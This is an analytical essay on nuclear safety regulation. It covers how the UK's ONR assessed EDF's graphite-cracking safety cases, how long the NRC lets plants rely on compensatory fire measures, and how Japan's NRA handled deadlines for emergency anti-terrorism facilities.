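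EDF attributed two of the bad results to an artificial symmetry in the model, and ONR accepted this. EDF did not dispute the bad results for cores with about 200 doubly cracked bricks, but argued that the shaking in the model was too severe. Its building model dated from the 1990s and tied the top of the concrete vessel around the core to the reactor building, which made the vessel move too much. EDF built a new model without that connection and kept the ground motion the same. Much less of the shaking reached the core, and in a comparable case the worst score fell from 1.54 to 0.22.

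A regulator has reason to be suspicious when a company revises an input after getting an unwelcome result. ONR's graphite inspector recognised that EDF could show tolerance only with the new building model, and a civil engineer at ONR assessed that model separately. The engineer was satisfied with it but noted that EDF had used best estimates for the vessel's properties. More pessimistic values roughly doubled the worst score, from 0.2 to 0.4, which still left a sizeable margin.

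The graphite inspector also found a gap in the evidence. EDF claimed that the core could tolerate 200 bricks with cracks wider than 12 mm, but none of its earthquake simulations with the new building model included a crack that wide. EDF supplied ten more simulations, and in one of them a key that helps hold the control-rod channels in place failed. The inspector judged the failure acceptable because the rest of the core would suffer little damage. ONR still rated the submission amber because of this gap and because EDF had needed to supply much more evidence on key strength and loose graphite.

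Counting cracked bricks can also mislead. EDF modelled 64 random arrangements of about 525 cracked bricks in normal operation. In 63 of them, the worst channel scored between 0.1 and 0.3. In the remaining arrangement it scored 0.4, entirely because of four bricks with wide cracks around one control-rod channel. Those four bricks would have had the same effect in an otherwise intact core. The inspector accepted the result because 0.4 is still low, but asked for EDF's future safety cases to include stronger evidence that worse clusters are sufficiently unlikely.

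### Loose graphite

At Davis-Besse, the NRC's calculation left out a kind of damage that was already happening. EDF's analysis of loose graphite had a similar weakness. Its inspections of the two reactors had found seven loose pieces and 51 fragments still roughly in place. But when EDF estimated how often debris would block the cooling gas, it considered only certain kinds of large piece, none of which it had yet seen. ONR's graphite inspector objected that EDF had ignored the only meaningful evidence about how debris forms.

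The analysis mattered because a small difference in the size of a blockage could have a large effect. EDF calculated that a piece covering 16.4% of the gas inlet to a fuel assembly would heat some of the metal around the fuel to its operating limit of 870°C, and that one covering 17.6% would heat it to its melting point of 1,350°C. Reactor instruments would not detect such a blockage until some of the metal had melted.

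EDF put the chance of a serious blockage at roughly 1 in 100,000 per year. An ONR inspector told colleagues to assume 1 in 10,000 because the true figure was so uncertain. ONR's fault studies inspector used that figure and found that EDF had not shown that every barrier against a release of radioactivity would survive. The fault studies inspector still judged the overall risk acceptable for four months, given the other protections. ONR required better arguments about debris before it would consider a longer period of operation.

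### Reactor 3 returns without an allowance

ONR published its graphite assessment for Reactor 4 in August 2019, about ten months after EDF shut the reactor down for inspection. Reactor 3 stayed shut for about 29 months, until ONR agreed in August 2020 that it could run for about six more months.

Reactor 3 had exceeded its allowance, and it was also harder to predict. It had the most cracks of any reactor of its type, so EDF had no more heavily cracked core to learn from. Reactor 4 would finish its four months at a younger age than Reactor 3 had already reached, so EDF could use Reactor 3 as a rough guide. The comparison was imperfect because Reactor 4 contained about 30 bricks prone to unusually fast shrinkage, and EDF predicted that it would end up with slightly more doubly cracked bricks than Reactor 3.

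| Number of cracked bricks | Both reactors until 2018 | Reactor 4, 2019 | Reactor 3, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational allowance | 350 | 700 | None |
| Demonstrated tolerance | 700 | 1,331 | 1,331 |
| Prediction for the end of the new period | – | 467 | 781 |
| Length of the new period | – | About 4 months | About 6 months |

EDF dropped the operational allowance from Reactor 3's new case. If it had kept the figure of 700 from Reactor 4's case, the prediction of 781 would have exceeded it. ONR's inspector considered that dropping the allowance did not weaken the case, because the allowance had been arbitrary and a substantial margin remained between 781 and 1,331.

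The more detailed numbers support the inspector. Most of the 781 bricks would have only a narrow crack. EDF predicted 49 bricks with two or more full-height cracks, while its earthquake analysis had covered 300. It predicted 22 with a single crack wider than 12 mm, where the analysis had covered 200. Still, an allowance is of little use as a limit if the operator can drop it in the same year that predicted cracking exceeds it.

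The tolerance of 1,331 also had less margin than EDF had thought. After ONR let Reactor 4 restart, EDF discovered two faults in the earthquake analysis that supported the reactor's four months of operation. Both had made the core look stronger than it was. The analysis had not properly included the rocking of the building, and some keys could be up to 45% weaker than EDF had assumed.

For Reactor 3, EDF corrected both faults and used the more pessimistic values for the building. The analysis then showed many more overloaded keys, and EDF had to consider that bricks might crack during the earthquake. It estimated that this could add as many as 100 bricks with two or more cracks, bringing the total to about 150, compared with the 300 it had analysed. ONR's inspector accepted this margin. But earlier cases had shown some room beyond the stated tolerance, while in this case the analysis appeared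 to go no further than the stated tolerance of 1,331.

These discoveries are a good argument for approving only short periods of operation. ONR could not have known about the faults when it approved Reactor 4's restart, but it had limited how long the reactor could run before EDF had to inspect it and justify its operation again.

### How good are the predictions?

ONR's inspector acknowledged that EDF had "significantly under predicted" the cracking in Reactor 3. A panel of independent graphite experts advising ONR also questioned EDF's assumption that an intact brick could never split promptly into three or more pieces. EDF had found a brick in Reactor 3 with two full-height cracks and three partial ones, only a year after an inspection showed no cracks in that channel. The panel thought such sudden breaks very unlikely but would not rule them out.

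Government statisticians warned that the 99.9% confidence level might not cover all the uncertainty about bricks with two or more cracks, because EDF had seen so few of them. The confidence level depends on the model being broadly right, and it doesn't account for processes the model omits, such as induced cracking before March 2018.

In response, EDF reran its predictions with harsher assumptions, including sudden breaks into three or more pieces. The results stayed below the proposed allowance, and the statisticians considered this a suitable way to handle the uncertainty. For Reactor 3, ONR's advisers also made their own predictions in 2020, which agreed well with EDF's.

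The predictions improved once EDF included induced cracking. EDF expected to find 24 cracked bricks in a representative sample of Reactor 4's channels in October 2018 and found 18. Reactor 4 and two reactors at Hinkley Point B, Hunterston's sister station, then ran under short permissions, and later inspections found cracking within the predicted range in all three. This is encouraging, but EDF already had some idea of what to expect from Reactor 3, which had more cracks than any of them.

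### Errors at Heysham 2 and Torness

By 2024 the leading reactors at Heysham 2 and Torness were approaching the limit of their existing safety case, and EDF submitted a new one that covered greater damage. ONR had set a hold point on the use of the new case. The new case does not fix how long a reactor may run, so EDF prepares a separate operational case after each inspection, using the latest results.

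While ONR was assessing the case, EDF found errors in its analysis for two similar stations, Heysham 1 and Hartlepool, and realised that the same errors could affect Heysham 2 and Torness. They concerned the temperature of the bricks and the strength of some of the joints between them. EDF expected little effect on the results and commissioned new calculations, which would take about two months.

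ONR's graphite inspector decided that waiting would not be proportionate. EDF had already run a study in which it reduced the strength of all the joints, and this had barely changed the distortion of the channels. The inspector also judged that the extra cracking over two months would be insignificant.

This was a stronger basis for going ahead than the NRC had at Davis-Besse. ONR knew what the suspected errors were and had a test that bore directly on one of them, whereas the NRC did not know what was under the boric acid. ONR asked EDF for two things:

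- to share the new calculations and confirm that they did not undermine the safety case, and
- to run a further study to confirm that broken joints in the control-rod columns would not meaningfully affect whether the rods could enter.

ONR recorded both requests as a single regulatory issue and planned to follow them up in its routine contact with EDF. It set no deadline for either request in the recommendations and did not specify what EDF would have to do if the new results were worse than expected.

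This kind of follow-up can slip, as happened with an earlier request. ONR had asked EDF to consider measuring the control-rod channels at the two stations to help check the distortion model against a real core. EDF replied that it intended to measure one channel at each planned shutdown, and ONR closed the issue on that basis. EDF had planned the first measurement for May 2023 at Heysham 2, but problems with the control systems prevented it. The next opportunity was at Torness in April 2024.

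EDF did not claim to have modelled the worst possible core. ONR's inspector had "reasonable confidence" that all the rods would go in, but acknowledged that this was not a guarantee. Regular inspections and the margin between the predicted damage and the damage that EDF had analysed were meant to cover the remaining uncertainty. The published assessment for Heysham 2 and Torness leaves out the energy limit, the predicted numbers of cracked bricks and most of the earthquake results, so outsiders have to rely on ONR's judgement that the margin is large enough. ONR had published those figures for Hunterston B, where anyone can compare 467 with 1,331.

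## When can a backup measure justify more time?

Operators who ask for more time often offer backup measures in return. These are second safeguards that an operator relies on while a required evaluation or safeguard is missing. FirstEnergy promised to assign a staff member to start Davis-Besse's emergency cooling by hand, and EDF could point to the flexible control rods and nitrogen system at Hunterston B. A backup measure that the operator uses only until it fixes the problem is called a compensatory measure.

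### What the regulator has to establish

No single regulation lists what a backup must do, but the NRC's guidance and its experience with fires suggest five tests. The regulator should establish that the backup:

- works against the same hazard as the missing safeguard,
- does not fail from the same cause,
- is ready now,
- has passed a realistic test, and
- can keep working for the whole delay.

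The first test is easy to fail without noticing. American rules require every reactor to have fire protection for at least one set of the cables and equipment needed to shut it down safely. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008), older plants with two sets in the same area can put a three-hour fire barrier between them. If the area has automatic detectors and sprinklers, they can instead separate the sets by more than 20 feet or enclose one in a one-hour barrier. Many plants met the rules by wrapping cables in fire-resistant material.

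When a fire barrier is defective, the usual compensatory measure is a fire watch, in which employees stay in the area or patrol it, typically once an hour, looking for hazards and early signs of fire. A patrol can detect a fire but can't hold it back as a barrier does. A fire that starts just after the patrol leaves can burn for nearly an hour before anyone returns, while a sound one-hour fire wrap around the cables would have protected them during that time. Where the plant already has automatic detectors, the patrol mostly duplicates them.

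A fire watch can still prevent a fire by spotting a hazard. The NRC's *Compensatory and Alternative Regulatory Measures for Nuclear Power Plant Fire Protection (CARMEN-FIRE)* accepts that strengthening one layer of protection can partly make up for a weakness in another, but adds that a fire watch alone is typically not enough if the defect could prevent a safe shutdown.

Under the NRC's *Compensatory Measures to Satisfy the Fire Protection Program Requirements* (2005), an operator who prefers a different measure has to evaluate it in writing. The evaluation should consider what could burn or start a fire in the area, how well people and equipment could detect and fight a fire, and the chance of human error. It must show that the change would not harm the plant's ability to shut down safely. Most operators can then make the change without asking the NRC first, although inspectors may check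 it later.

Readiness is hardest to judge when the backup is a person. Staff at one site told GAO that a safe shutdown during a fire could require more than 20 manual actions within 25 minutes. One person doing them one at a time would have little more than a minute for each. The Davis-Besse operator would also have had other duties.

Passing a formal test may not show that a safety measure works. Thermo-Lag, a popular fire wrap, passed its manufacturer's tests but failed later ones. In 1992 the NRC's Inspector General found that the agency and plant owners had accepted falsified results. Another wrap, Hemyc, did poorly in small-scale tests in 1993, but the NRC did not start full testing until 2001 or tell plants to correct the problem until 2006. Meanwhile, plants used fire watches to make up for wraps they had installed as protection.

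### Why two safeguards can fail together

Suppose the main safeguard fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and the backup fails once in every 10. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in every 1,000 times.

Now suppose that 20% of the events that defeat the main safeguard also disable the backup. Out of 1,000 demands, the main safeguard fails 10 times. In two of those cases, the same event also disables the backup. In the other eight, the backup fails a tenth of the time, which adds 0.8. Both safeguards therefore fail 2.8 times in 1,000, nearly three times as often as they would if they failed independently.

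In general, if p is the chance that the main safeguard fails, q the chance that the backup fails by itself, and c the share of main failures that also disable the backup:

chance that both fail = p × [c + (1 − c) × q]

A more reliable backup doesn't help much if c, the share of failures that also disable the backup, stays the same. If the backup failed once in 100 times instead of once in 10, the chance of both failing would only drop from 2.8 to 2.08 in 1,000. Keeping the original backup but halving c to 10% would lower it to 1.9 in 1,000. Moving a backup pump to higher ground may therefore help more than buying a more reliable one.

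Dependence between safeguards can also affect whether a regulator grants more time. Suppose a plant has only its main safeguard, which is overdue for inspection and may now fail one time in 20. The operator offers to add a backup that fails one time in 10.

| Arrangement | Failures per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|
| Main safeguard in good condition, no backup | 10 |
| Doubtful main safeguard, independent backup | 5 |
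| Doubtful main safeguard, backup shares 20% of its failures | 14 |
| No main safeguard, backup alone | 100 |

The plant would be safer than before with an independent backup, but less safe with one that shares a fifth of the failures. This comparison is valid only if the backup is new. If the plant already had it, the earlier risk was lower than 10 in 1,000, and the operator would be counting the same protection twice.

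It is hard to estimate c because events that disable several safeguards are rare. One happened in 1975 at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, where a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety. It impaired the reactor's cooling systems and prevented the operators from monitoring the reactor normally, because safeguards that had seemed separate depended on cables that one fire could reach.

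Engineers kept underestimating this kind of dependence after Browns Ferry. Fire can cause short circuits that start or stop equipment unexpectedly, and the NRC had approved plants' plans to handle these malfunctions one at a time. Industry tests in 2001 showed that several could happen at once or in quick succession. Industry officials replied that the tests represented the worst case and that such combinations were highly improbable. But malfunctions caused by the same fire are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would make the combination look rarer than it is.

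### Temporary patrols that lasted for years

In 2008 GAO found that some plants had used compensatory measures for years instead of making repairs. One had relied on fire watches for more than five years rather than replace faulty seals in its fire barriers. The NRC's regulations required prompt correction but set no maximum period. The agency also had no central record of which plants were using these measures or for how long. Its resident inspectors knew what was happening at their own plants, but headquarters rarely reviewed the information.

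GAO recommended that the NRC define how long a compensatory measure could last and identify the plants that had exceeded that time. For measures that mattered to safety, the NRC would also set a point at which the operator had to make the repair or apply for an exemption. This would have forced a decision without requiring every plant to finish its repairs by the same date.

The NRC conceded to Congress, in a response sent by its then chairman (Klein 2008), that long reliance on compensatory measures was "not ideal". But it maintained that their duration "does not introduce a safety concern", because plants have several layers of protection and the defects did not invalidate that approach.

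This is hard to reconcile with the NRC's method of calculating risk, in which the added probability of an accident grows with the length of the delay. The length would not matter if a patrol protected the plant as well as the missing barrier would have, but in that case the operator could have applied for an exemption and had the NRC examine the claim. The agency had already granted about 900 exemptions from its fire rules. GAO also reported the NRC's view that fire safety can be considered degraded when manual actions or compensatory measures replace passive protection such as barriers.

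The accident record gives the NRC some support. Plants reported 125 fires from 1995 to 2007, and according to the agency none threatened a safe shutdown. But 104 reactors over 13 years provide only about 1,350 reactor-years of experience. With no serious fire in that time, we can be 95% confident only that such fires happen less than about once in 450 reactor-years. Adding the years back to 1975 would lower that upper limit, but not close to the 1 in 100,000 per year that the NRC uses to judge changes in core damage frequency. The record also provides little evidence of how well patrols would have worked in a serious fire.

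Since 2004 the NRC has let plants replace the detailed fire rules with an analysis of where fire is most dangerous, an approach it hoped would remove the need for many of the patrols. By 2012, operators of 47 of the 104 American reactors had chosen this route, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). The operator of one plant said that modifications and its risk analysis would let it end its long-term measures, most of which were fire watches. Another plant had not restored its degraded fire wrap but had installed sensitive detectors nearby. Its operator justified keeping this arrangement based on an analysis that found the wrap and detectors together gave enough protection.

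The transition also gave plants a reason to wait, because the NRC suspended some enforcement while they prepared their applications. In 2008, GAO found that most plants answering an industry survey expected to need more than the three years offered. Among plants that kept the old rules, the number of areas under long-term compensatory measures rose between June and December 2011. NRC officials thought this was because operators were working on simultaneous short circuits, but they had not checked. They expected the number to fall after a November 2012 deadline for that work, but later said they were no longer sure.

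By then the NRC and an industry research institute had defined "long-term" as more than 18 months, roughly the time to the next refuelling shutdown. The NRC used this figure to collect data and said it expected repairs within that time, but an operator could justify taking longer.

### The NRC declines to set a limit

In May 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists and Beyond Nuclear, two groups critical of the nuclear industry, petitioned the NRC for enforceable rules on compensatory measures, including a maximum duration. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ad Hoc Fire Protection at Nuclear Plants Not Good Enough* lists a dozen reactors, including Davis-Besse, that used compensatory measures instead of complying with the fire rules, and claims that some had done so for decades.

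The petitioners cited Waterford, a plant in Louisiana. In 1995 inspectors found that workers there had redefined a "continuous" fire watch so that a patrol could pass through the area every 15 to 20 minutes instead of someone staying there. The petitioners complained that the NRC took no enforcement action and responded only with general guidance, which plants do not have to follow.

The NRC refused the petition in April 2020. The NRC's *Fire Protection Compensatory Measures* explains that each plant's licence requires it to follow its approved fire programme, so failing to carry out a required patrol is a violation. This is a good answer to the claim that the measures are unregulated, but not to the complaint about duration, since a plant could carry out every patrol on time for ten years without repairing the barrier. On duration, the NRC relied on its expectation that operators correct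 problems at a pace that matches each problem's importance to safety.

The NRC also pointed out that most long-term measures dated from periods when it had suspended enforcement, or were at plants changing to the new rules. The suspensions had expired for plants that kept the old rules. Plants changing to the new rules had deadlines in their licences, and the NRC would consider enforcement against any that missed them. Those deadlines deal with much of the backlog, but they do not limit how long a measure can stay in place for the next defect. The NRC repeated its 2008 position on duration almost word for word.

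Regulators can set different time limits for different defects, as aviation authorities do when they let airliners fly with certain broken equipment. A missing door handle and a defective cable wrap should not have the same deadline, and a short limit for all defects could force a shutdown for a minor fault.

### Portable equipment after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. A year later the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for events more severe than their designers had assumed. Operators brought in portable pumps, generators and hoses, called FLEX equipment. Over the same period, they worked with NRC staff and used modern methods to recalculate the earthquakes and floods that each site could face. Japan also required permanent emergency control facilities, separate from the main control rooms.

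Plants kept running during the recalculations, which took years. The portable equipment gave them extra protection in the meantime, without anyone needing to know exactly how large a flood or earthquake might be. But the equipment still had to survive the event. If floodwater ruins a pump in its storage building, the pump can't help during that flood, even if it would work well after a power cut. For floods above the level of the building, c in the formula is close to 1.

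In December 2016 NRC staff proposed a permanent rule that would have dealt with this. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019), the rule would have required owners to protect against the hazards their sites face today, rather than those engineers estimated decades ago with methods that are now obsolete. On 24 January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove that requirement. The NRC (2019) published a joint statement by the majority (chairman Kristine Svinicki and commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright) and separate views from the dissenters (Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns).

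According to Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), the majority objected that staff had not properly considered the NRC's "backfit" rule. That rule generally prevents the agency from imposing new requirements on existing plants unless the gain in safety is substantial and justifies the cost. The NRC instructed staff to use existing procedures to decide whether each plant's licence needed changing in light of the new hazard estimates. This approach avoids making every plant pay for upgrades that only some may need.

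The dissenters argued that the NRC was abandoning the rule's purpose. In views the NRC published, one wrote that the rule was supposed to combine the two efforts by requiring reasonable protection of the portable equipment against the recalculated hazards. Baran said the changes would "significantly weaken what will be the agency's most enduring action" after Fukushima, according to Beyond Nuclear's *NRC Commissioners in Partisan Vote Slash Agency Rulemaking*. Two Democratic senators later challenged Svinicki over the decision to leave out the newer data, Exchange Monitor reported.

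The dissenters have the better argument about the equipment. Plants keep portable pumps mainly because an extreme event might disable the permanent ones, so the portable pumps should be able to survive an event as severe as the most credible current estimate. The majority's approach could still achieve this at plants where the new estimates are worse than the old ones. But it requires NRC staff to show that a particular plant needs stronger protection, whereas the proposed rule would have required every operator to provide it.

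The NRC's final rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), made the requirements of the 2012 orders permanent. It requires plants to keep the resources and procedures to cool the reactor and its spent fuel after an extreme event (NRC announcement, 2019). Some of the hazard reviews were still open when the NRC voted on the rule, nearly seven years after the orders.

### A bridge to compliance or a substitute for it

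A backup measure is a bridge to compliance if the operator has committed to a specific repair or evaluation, with a date and the money and staff to meet it. The permission should expire on that date unless the regulator makes a new decision. Otherwise the operator can keep the cheaper arrangement by doing nothing. A backup can still be a bridge rather than a substitute after one extension, but the operator should have to explain what went wrong and show again that the backup meets the five tests, because equipment and staff that can cope for a month may not cope for five years.

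A permanent substitute can also be legitimate. The plant that put sensitive detectors beside its degraded fire wrap intended to keep them, so it had to justify them as part of its permanent protection. The regulator should judge a permanent substitute against the original requirement and over the plant's full remaining life. The five-year fire watch never had to meet that standard because it was always officially temporary.

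## When do regulators enforce a deadline, and when do they move it?

A backup measure with an end date leads to compliance only if the regulator acts when that date arrives. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has enforced one such deadline and postponed another. In March 2020 a working reactor shut down because its operator had not finished an emergency facility on time. In August 2026 the NRA postponed the deadline for another reactor, four months before that reactor would have had to shut down.

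### Why the NRA allowed five years

The NRA introduced new safety rules in July 2013, after the Fukushima meltdowns. They required each reactor to have a separate facility from which staff could cool it if an attack, such as a deliberate airliner crash, destroyed the main control room. Journalists usually call this an anti-terrorism facility. *Application of back-fitting rules* (Yamanaka, 2019) describes one with its own control room, power, water and pumps, perhaps 100 metres from the reactor building. Staff there could inject water into the reactor, spray the inside of the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) and release gas through a filter. The deadlines for this facility also apply to a third permanent supply of direct-current power.

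Operators could run their reactors for up to five years without the facility. Yamanaka, then an NRA commissioner, explained that the NRA sets such periods by considering first the risk of waiting and then the time operators need, and gives more weight to the risk. The NRA thought the risk acceptable because the main plant and its mobile equipment already had to be able to cope with a severe accident, so the new facility was a backup. A grace period also makes it easier to adopt a new requirement, because the regulator does not have to immediately shut every plant that fails to meet it. But Yamanaka wrote that once the NRA had set a deadline, it would in principle not change it to suit an individual company.

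The five years are the usual length of a transitional period in Japanese law, according to the NRA secretariat's *実用発電用原子炉及びその附属施設の位置、構造及び設備の基準に関する規則及び実用発電用原子炉及びその附属施設の技術基準に関する規則の改正案及び意見公募の実施* (2026), which presented the latest draft rule. The five years did not come from a construction schedule.

At first the five years ran from July 2013 for every plant, so all the emergency facilities were due in July 2018. In November 2015 the NRA decided that the five years would instead start when it approved each main plant's detailed construction plan, and it amended the rule in January 2016. Engineers designing an emergency facility needed to know what earthquake the main plant had to withstand, where its pipes ran, and what pressures and temperatures to expect. They could not settle these details until the NRA finished its review, which was taking much longer than expected.

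This was a good reason to move the date, because the operators could not finish the design without a decision from the regulator. The extensions were also generous. The deadline for Sendai 1, in south-western Japan, moved by 20 months to March 2020, and the deadline for two reactors at Ohi eventually moved by four years to August 2022.

### The NRA refuses more time

In April 2019 three companies (Kansai, Kyushu and Shikoku Electric Power) told the NRA that they would miss the new dates too. They asked for more time for ten reactors at five plants, where the work could take up to three years, UPI reported. The NRA refused within about a week. Its chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, said that no natural disaster had prevented the companies from doing the work.

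According to the campaigner Sakagami (2026), in *「テロ対策施設」猶予期間 電力会社救済・規制緩和に反対 パブコメを出そう*, another reason the NRA refused was its fear that if it postponed the deadline, it could no longer apply new safety requirements to old plants. Every such requirement depends on operators believing that the grace period will end.

In June 2019 the NRA decided how it would enforce the deadline. World Nuclear News' *Safety upgrade delays could take Japanese units offline* reports that an operator whose facility was unfinished six weeks before the deadline would get a chance to explain. About a week before it, the NRA could order the reactor to stop, and the operator would have to bring it to cold shutdown within a day of missing the date.

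Kyushu then asked what would happen if it shut its reactors down voluntarily. In October the NRA agreed not to issue an order if there was firm evidence that a reactor would already be shut down for inspection on the deadline. It would accept a written commitment to keep the reactor in cold shutdown until the facility had passed its checks. This spared the company a formal sanction but still kept the reactor from running.

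Kyushu took Sendai 1 offline in March 2020, just before the deadline for completing its emergency facility. It was the first Japanese reactor to shut down because this facility was unfinished, according to World Nuclear News' *Kyushu misses deadline for Sendai 1 emergency facilities* (2020). The company reduced the cost of the shutdown by using the time for routine inspections, which it expected to take about ten months. The NRA confirmed that the facility was complete on 11 November, almost eight months after the deadline.

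The refusal seems to have sped up the work. In 2019 Kyushu and Kansai expected the facilities with the earliest deadlines, at Sendai and Takahama, to be about a year late. The facilities at Sendai 1 and 2 and Takahama 3 and 4 were four to eight months late. The companies may have exaggerated their forecasts to support the request, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference. But a Shikoku spokesman said after the refusal that the company would try to shorten its construction schedule, and the NRA later acknowledged that operators had worked day and night.

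### From a three-year request to a new starting date

The industry tried again in 2025, when operators asked for three more years at all plants, mainly because a change in labour law had tightened limits on overtime in construction. *NRA to Conduct Additional Hearings on Requests to Extend Deadlines* (2025), from the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, reports that the commissioners disagreed in October. Some wanted to be flexible because the whole construction industry had the same problem. Others warned that extending the deadline from five years to eight could change the level of risk and would need a thorough explanation to the public.

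The NRA rejected the labour argument because it found no evidence that limiting each worker's overtime directly lengthened a whole construction project, where builders can hire more people or add shifts. But on 18 February 2026 it decided to reconsider the deadline, because 11 of the 12 reactors that had completed a facility had done so late. Yamanaka, by then the NRA's chairman, said it was not a regulator's job "to enforce rules that cannot be followed", according to The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026).

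On 1 April the commissioners approved a plan that kept the five-year period but moved its start again, to the date when the NRA gave its final confirmation that the main plant was ready for commercial operation. NRA staff argued that by then the operator would have finished the main safety upgrades and the training for severe accidents, and could concentrate on the emergency facility. According to JAIF, Yamanaka denied that this was a simple extension and described it as an improvement based on ten years of experience.

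The NRA invited public comments in June, received 152, and approved the change on 26 August. The draft rule was to take effect on the day of its official publication. By late November, Jiji Press' *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant* was giving Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6's new deadline of April 2031 for its facility, so the rule appears to be in force.

### Who gained

Three operating reactors gained time. Two others, whose deadlines had already passed, gained nothing and cannot run until their facilities are finished.

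| Reactor | Start of commercial operation | Old deadline | New deadline | Years it may run without the facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa 2 | 26 December 2024 | 22 December 2026 | 25 December 2029 | 5 instead of 2 |
| Shimane 2 | 10 January 2025 | 29 August 2028 | 9 January 2030 | 5 instead of 3.6 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | 16 April 2026 | 1 September 2029 | 15 April 2031 | 5 instead of 3.4 |
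| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 | – | 13 October 2025 | No change | None |
| Tokai No. 2 | – | 17 October 2023 | No change | None |

Onagawa 2, in north-eastern Japan, gained the most time. Its operator, Tohoku Electric Power, received almost exactly the three extra years that the NRA had refused to give the whole industry. The deadline is now eight years after the approval of the main construction plan, a length of time that had worried some of the commissioners.

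In its secretariat's reply to public comments, *実用発電用原子炉及びその附属施設の位置、構造及び設備の基準に関する規則及び実用発電用原子炉及びその附属施設の技術基準に関する規則案に対する意見公募の結果及び規則の改正* (2026), the NRA defends excluding Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 and Tokai No. 2. It argues that a second grace period for a plant that has already missed its deadline could remove the operator's incentive to build early. That concern is sensible, but it also applies to Onagawa, which was about to miss its own deadline. Operators could conclude that their treatment depends on whether the regulator changes the rule before or after their deadline passes. Yamanaka answered that the NRA had looked at overall performance and had not changed the rule to suit particular plants.

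One commenter pointed out an odd result at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had prepared unit 7 for restart first, but unit 7 must stay shut because it lacks a kind of facility that unit 6 is running without.

### Was the old deadline impossible?

The dates in the NRA secretariat's June paper suggest that the old deadline was only somewhat too short, even though just one reactor in twelve met it. Ohi 4 met its deadline with two weeks to spare, and nine others were between about three and nine months late. Takahama 1 and 2 missed theirs by more than two years, but they were still undergoing their main safety upgrades and did not enter commercial operation until after their emergency facilities were complete.

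A grace period of six years from the approval of the construction plan would therefore have been enough for every reactor except Takahama 1 and 2, which did not need one. Under that rule, Onagawa's deadline would have moved by one year instead of three. Several commenters made a similar point by comparing the extra time with the delays at earlier facilities.

If the NRA had used the new rule from the start, nine of the twelve reactors would have met their deadlines, and Sendai 1, Sendai 2 and Ikata 3 would have missed theirs by one or two months. This assumes that the operators would have worked as fast with a later deadline, and the experience of 2019 suggests they might not have.

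Onagawa may have needed more time than earlier plants. Tohoku applied for permission to build its facility two weeks after the five years began, and its two main applications spent a total of about three years and eight months under review. The NRA approved the facility's detailed construction plan in December 2025, only a year before the deadline. Takahama 3 spent slightly longer under review and was only four months late, but Kansai had applied seven months before that reactor's five years began.

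One commenter says that no operator of a boiling-water reactor has yet finished an emergency facility. Onagawa 2, Shimane 2 and the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa units are boiling-water reactors, so the first twelve may not be a reliable guide to how long their facilities will take.

These are better arguments than the general claim that the old rule was impossible to follow. If the NRA had relied on them, it could have given more time to operators who applied promptly and waited a long time for approval. Some commenters wanted deadlines to reflect the conditions at each plant. The NRA refused because it wanted to treat companies equally and could not predict their individual circumstances. But the extensions are unequal, since one reactor gained three years and another 16 months, depending on how soon each began to operate after its construction plan was approved.

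### Running without the facility

Many commenters asked why a reactor should run without a facility that the rules require. The NRA replied that plants without one already have the equipment they need to deal with a severe accident, and that the facility makes this protection more reliable. The NRA therefore sees no problem with reactors operating during the grace period.

This reply is least convincing for the kind of attack the facility was meant to withstand. The NRA requires the facility to be far enough from the reactor building, or strong enough, that one attack does not destroy both. Until the facility exists, staff must rely on the main plant and mobile equipment, and one commenter asked what they would do if nobody could get near the reactor building. The backup may then fail from the same cause as the main safeguard. Another objection came from the NRA's own 2012 design principles,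 under which each layer of protection should be designed on the assumption that the layers before it have failed.

The NRA also argued that the new starting point makes no major difference to safety, because the used fuel on site has cooled enough before a plant's final confirmation that staff are unlikely to need the emergency facility. This is broadly right, although a reactor runs for a time before confirmation. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, for example, restarted in January 2026, about three months before its five-year period began.

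But the argument also counts against the grace period. If a reactor poses little danger before it starts and more afterwards, the safest time to finish the facility is before startup. One commenter therefore proposed making completion a condition of commercial operation. The NRA gave only its standard reply that operating during the grace period is acceptable. Another commenter wanted the change to cover plants already past their deadlines. The NRA replied that it had mentioned the cooled fuel only as a general fact and had not based the change on it.

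The new rule improves on the old one in one respect, by directly limiting how long a reactor can run without the facility. The old rule limited this only indirectly, and the time allowed varied widely. Sendai 1 could run for four and a half years without its facility, while Mihama 3, which took much longer to return to service, had three months. The new rule allows every reactor up to five years.

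The NRA said this would not greatly increase the time reactors run without the facility, compared with past experience. This is true of reactors like Sendai 1, but Onagawa's allowance has more than doubled. The NRA gave no estimate of the added risk in its standard reply to commenters on this point. The chance of an attack is very hard to estimate, but the NRA could at least have calculated how much the facility would help in accidents with other causes.

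The case for a grace period is weaker for reactors that have never operated. Shimane 3, Ohma and Higashidori 1 are still under construction, and each will get five years from the date the NRA confirms the whole plant. One commenter noted that no radioactive contamination complicates the work at these sites, so the operators should have the emergency facilities ready when the reactors start. The NRA answered with its general statement that operating during a grace period is acceptable, which does not explain why these plants need one.

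### What should start the clock?

The NRA has counted the grace period from three different starting dates: the day the new rules took effect, the day it approved a plant's construction plan, and the day it confirmed that the plant was ready for commercial operation. The grace period has always been five years, which helped the NRA present the latest change as something other than an extension. How strict a deadline is depends on the calendar date on which it falls and how long the plant can operate before then.

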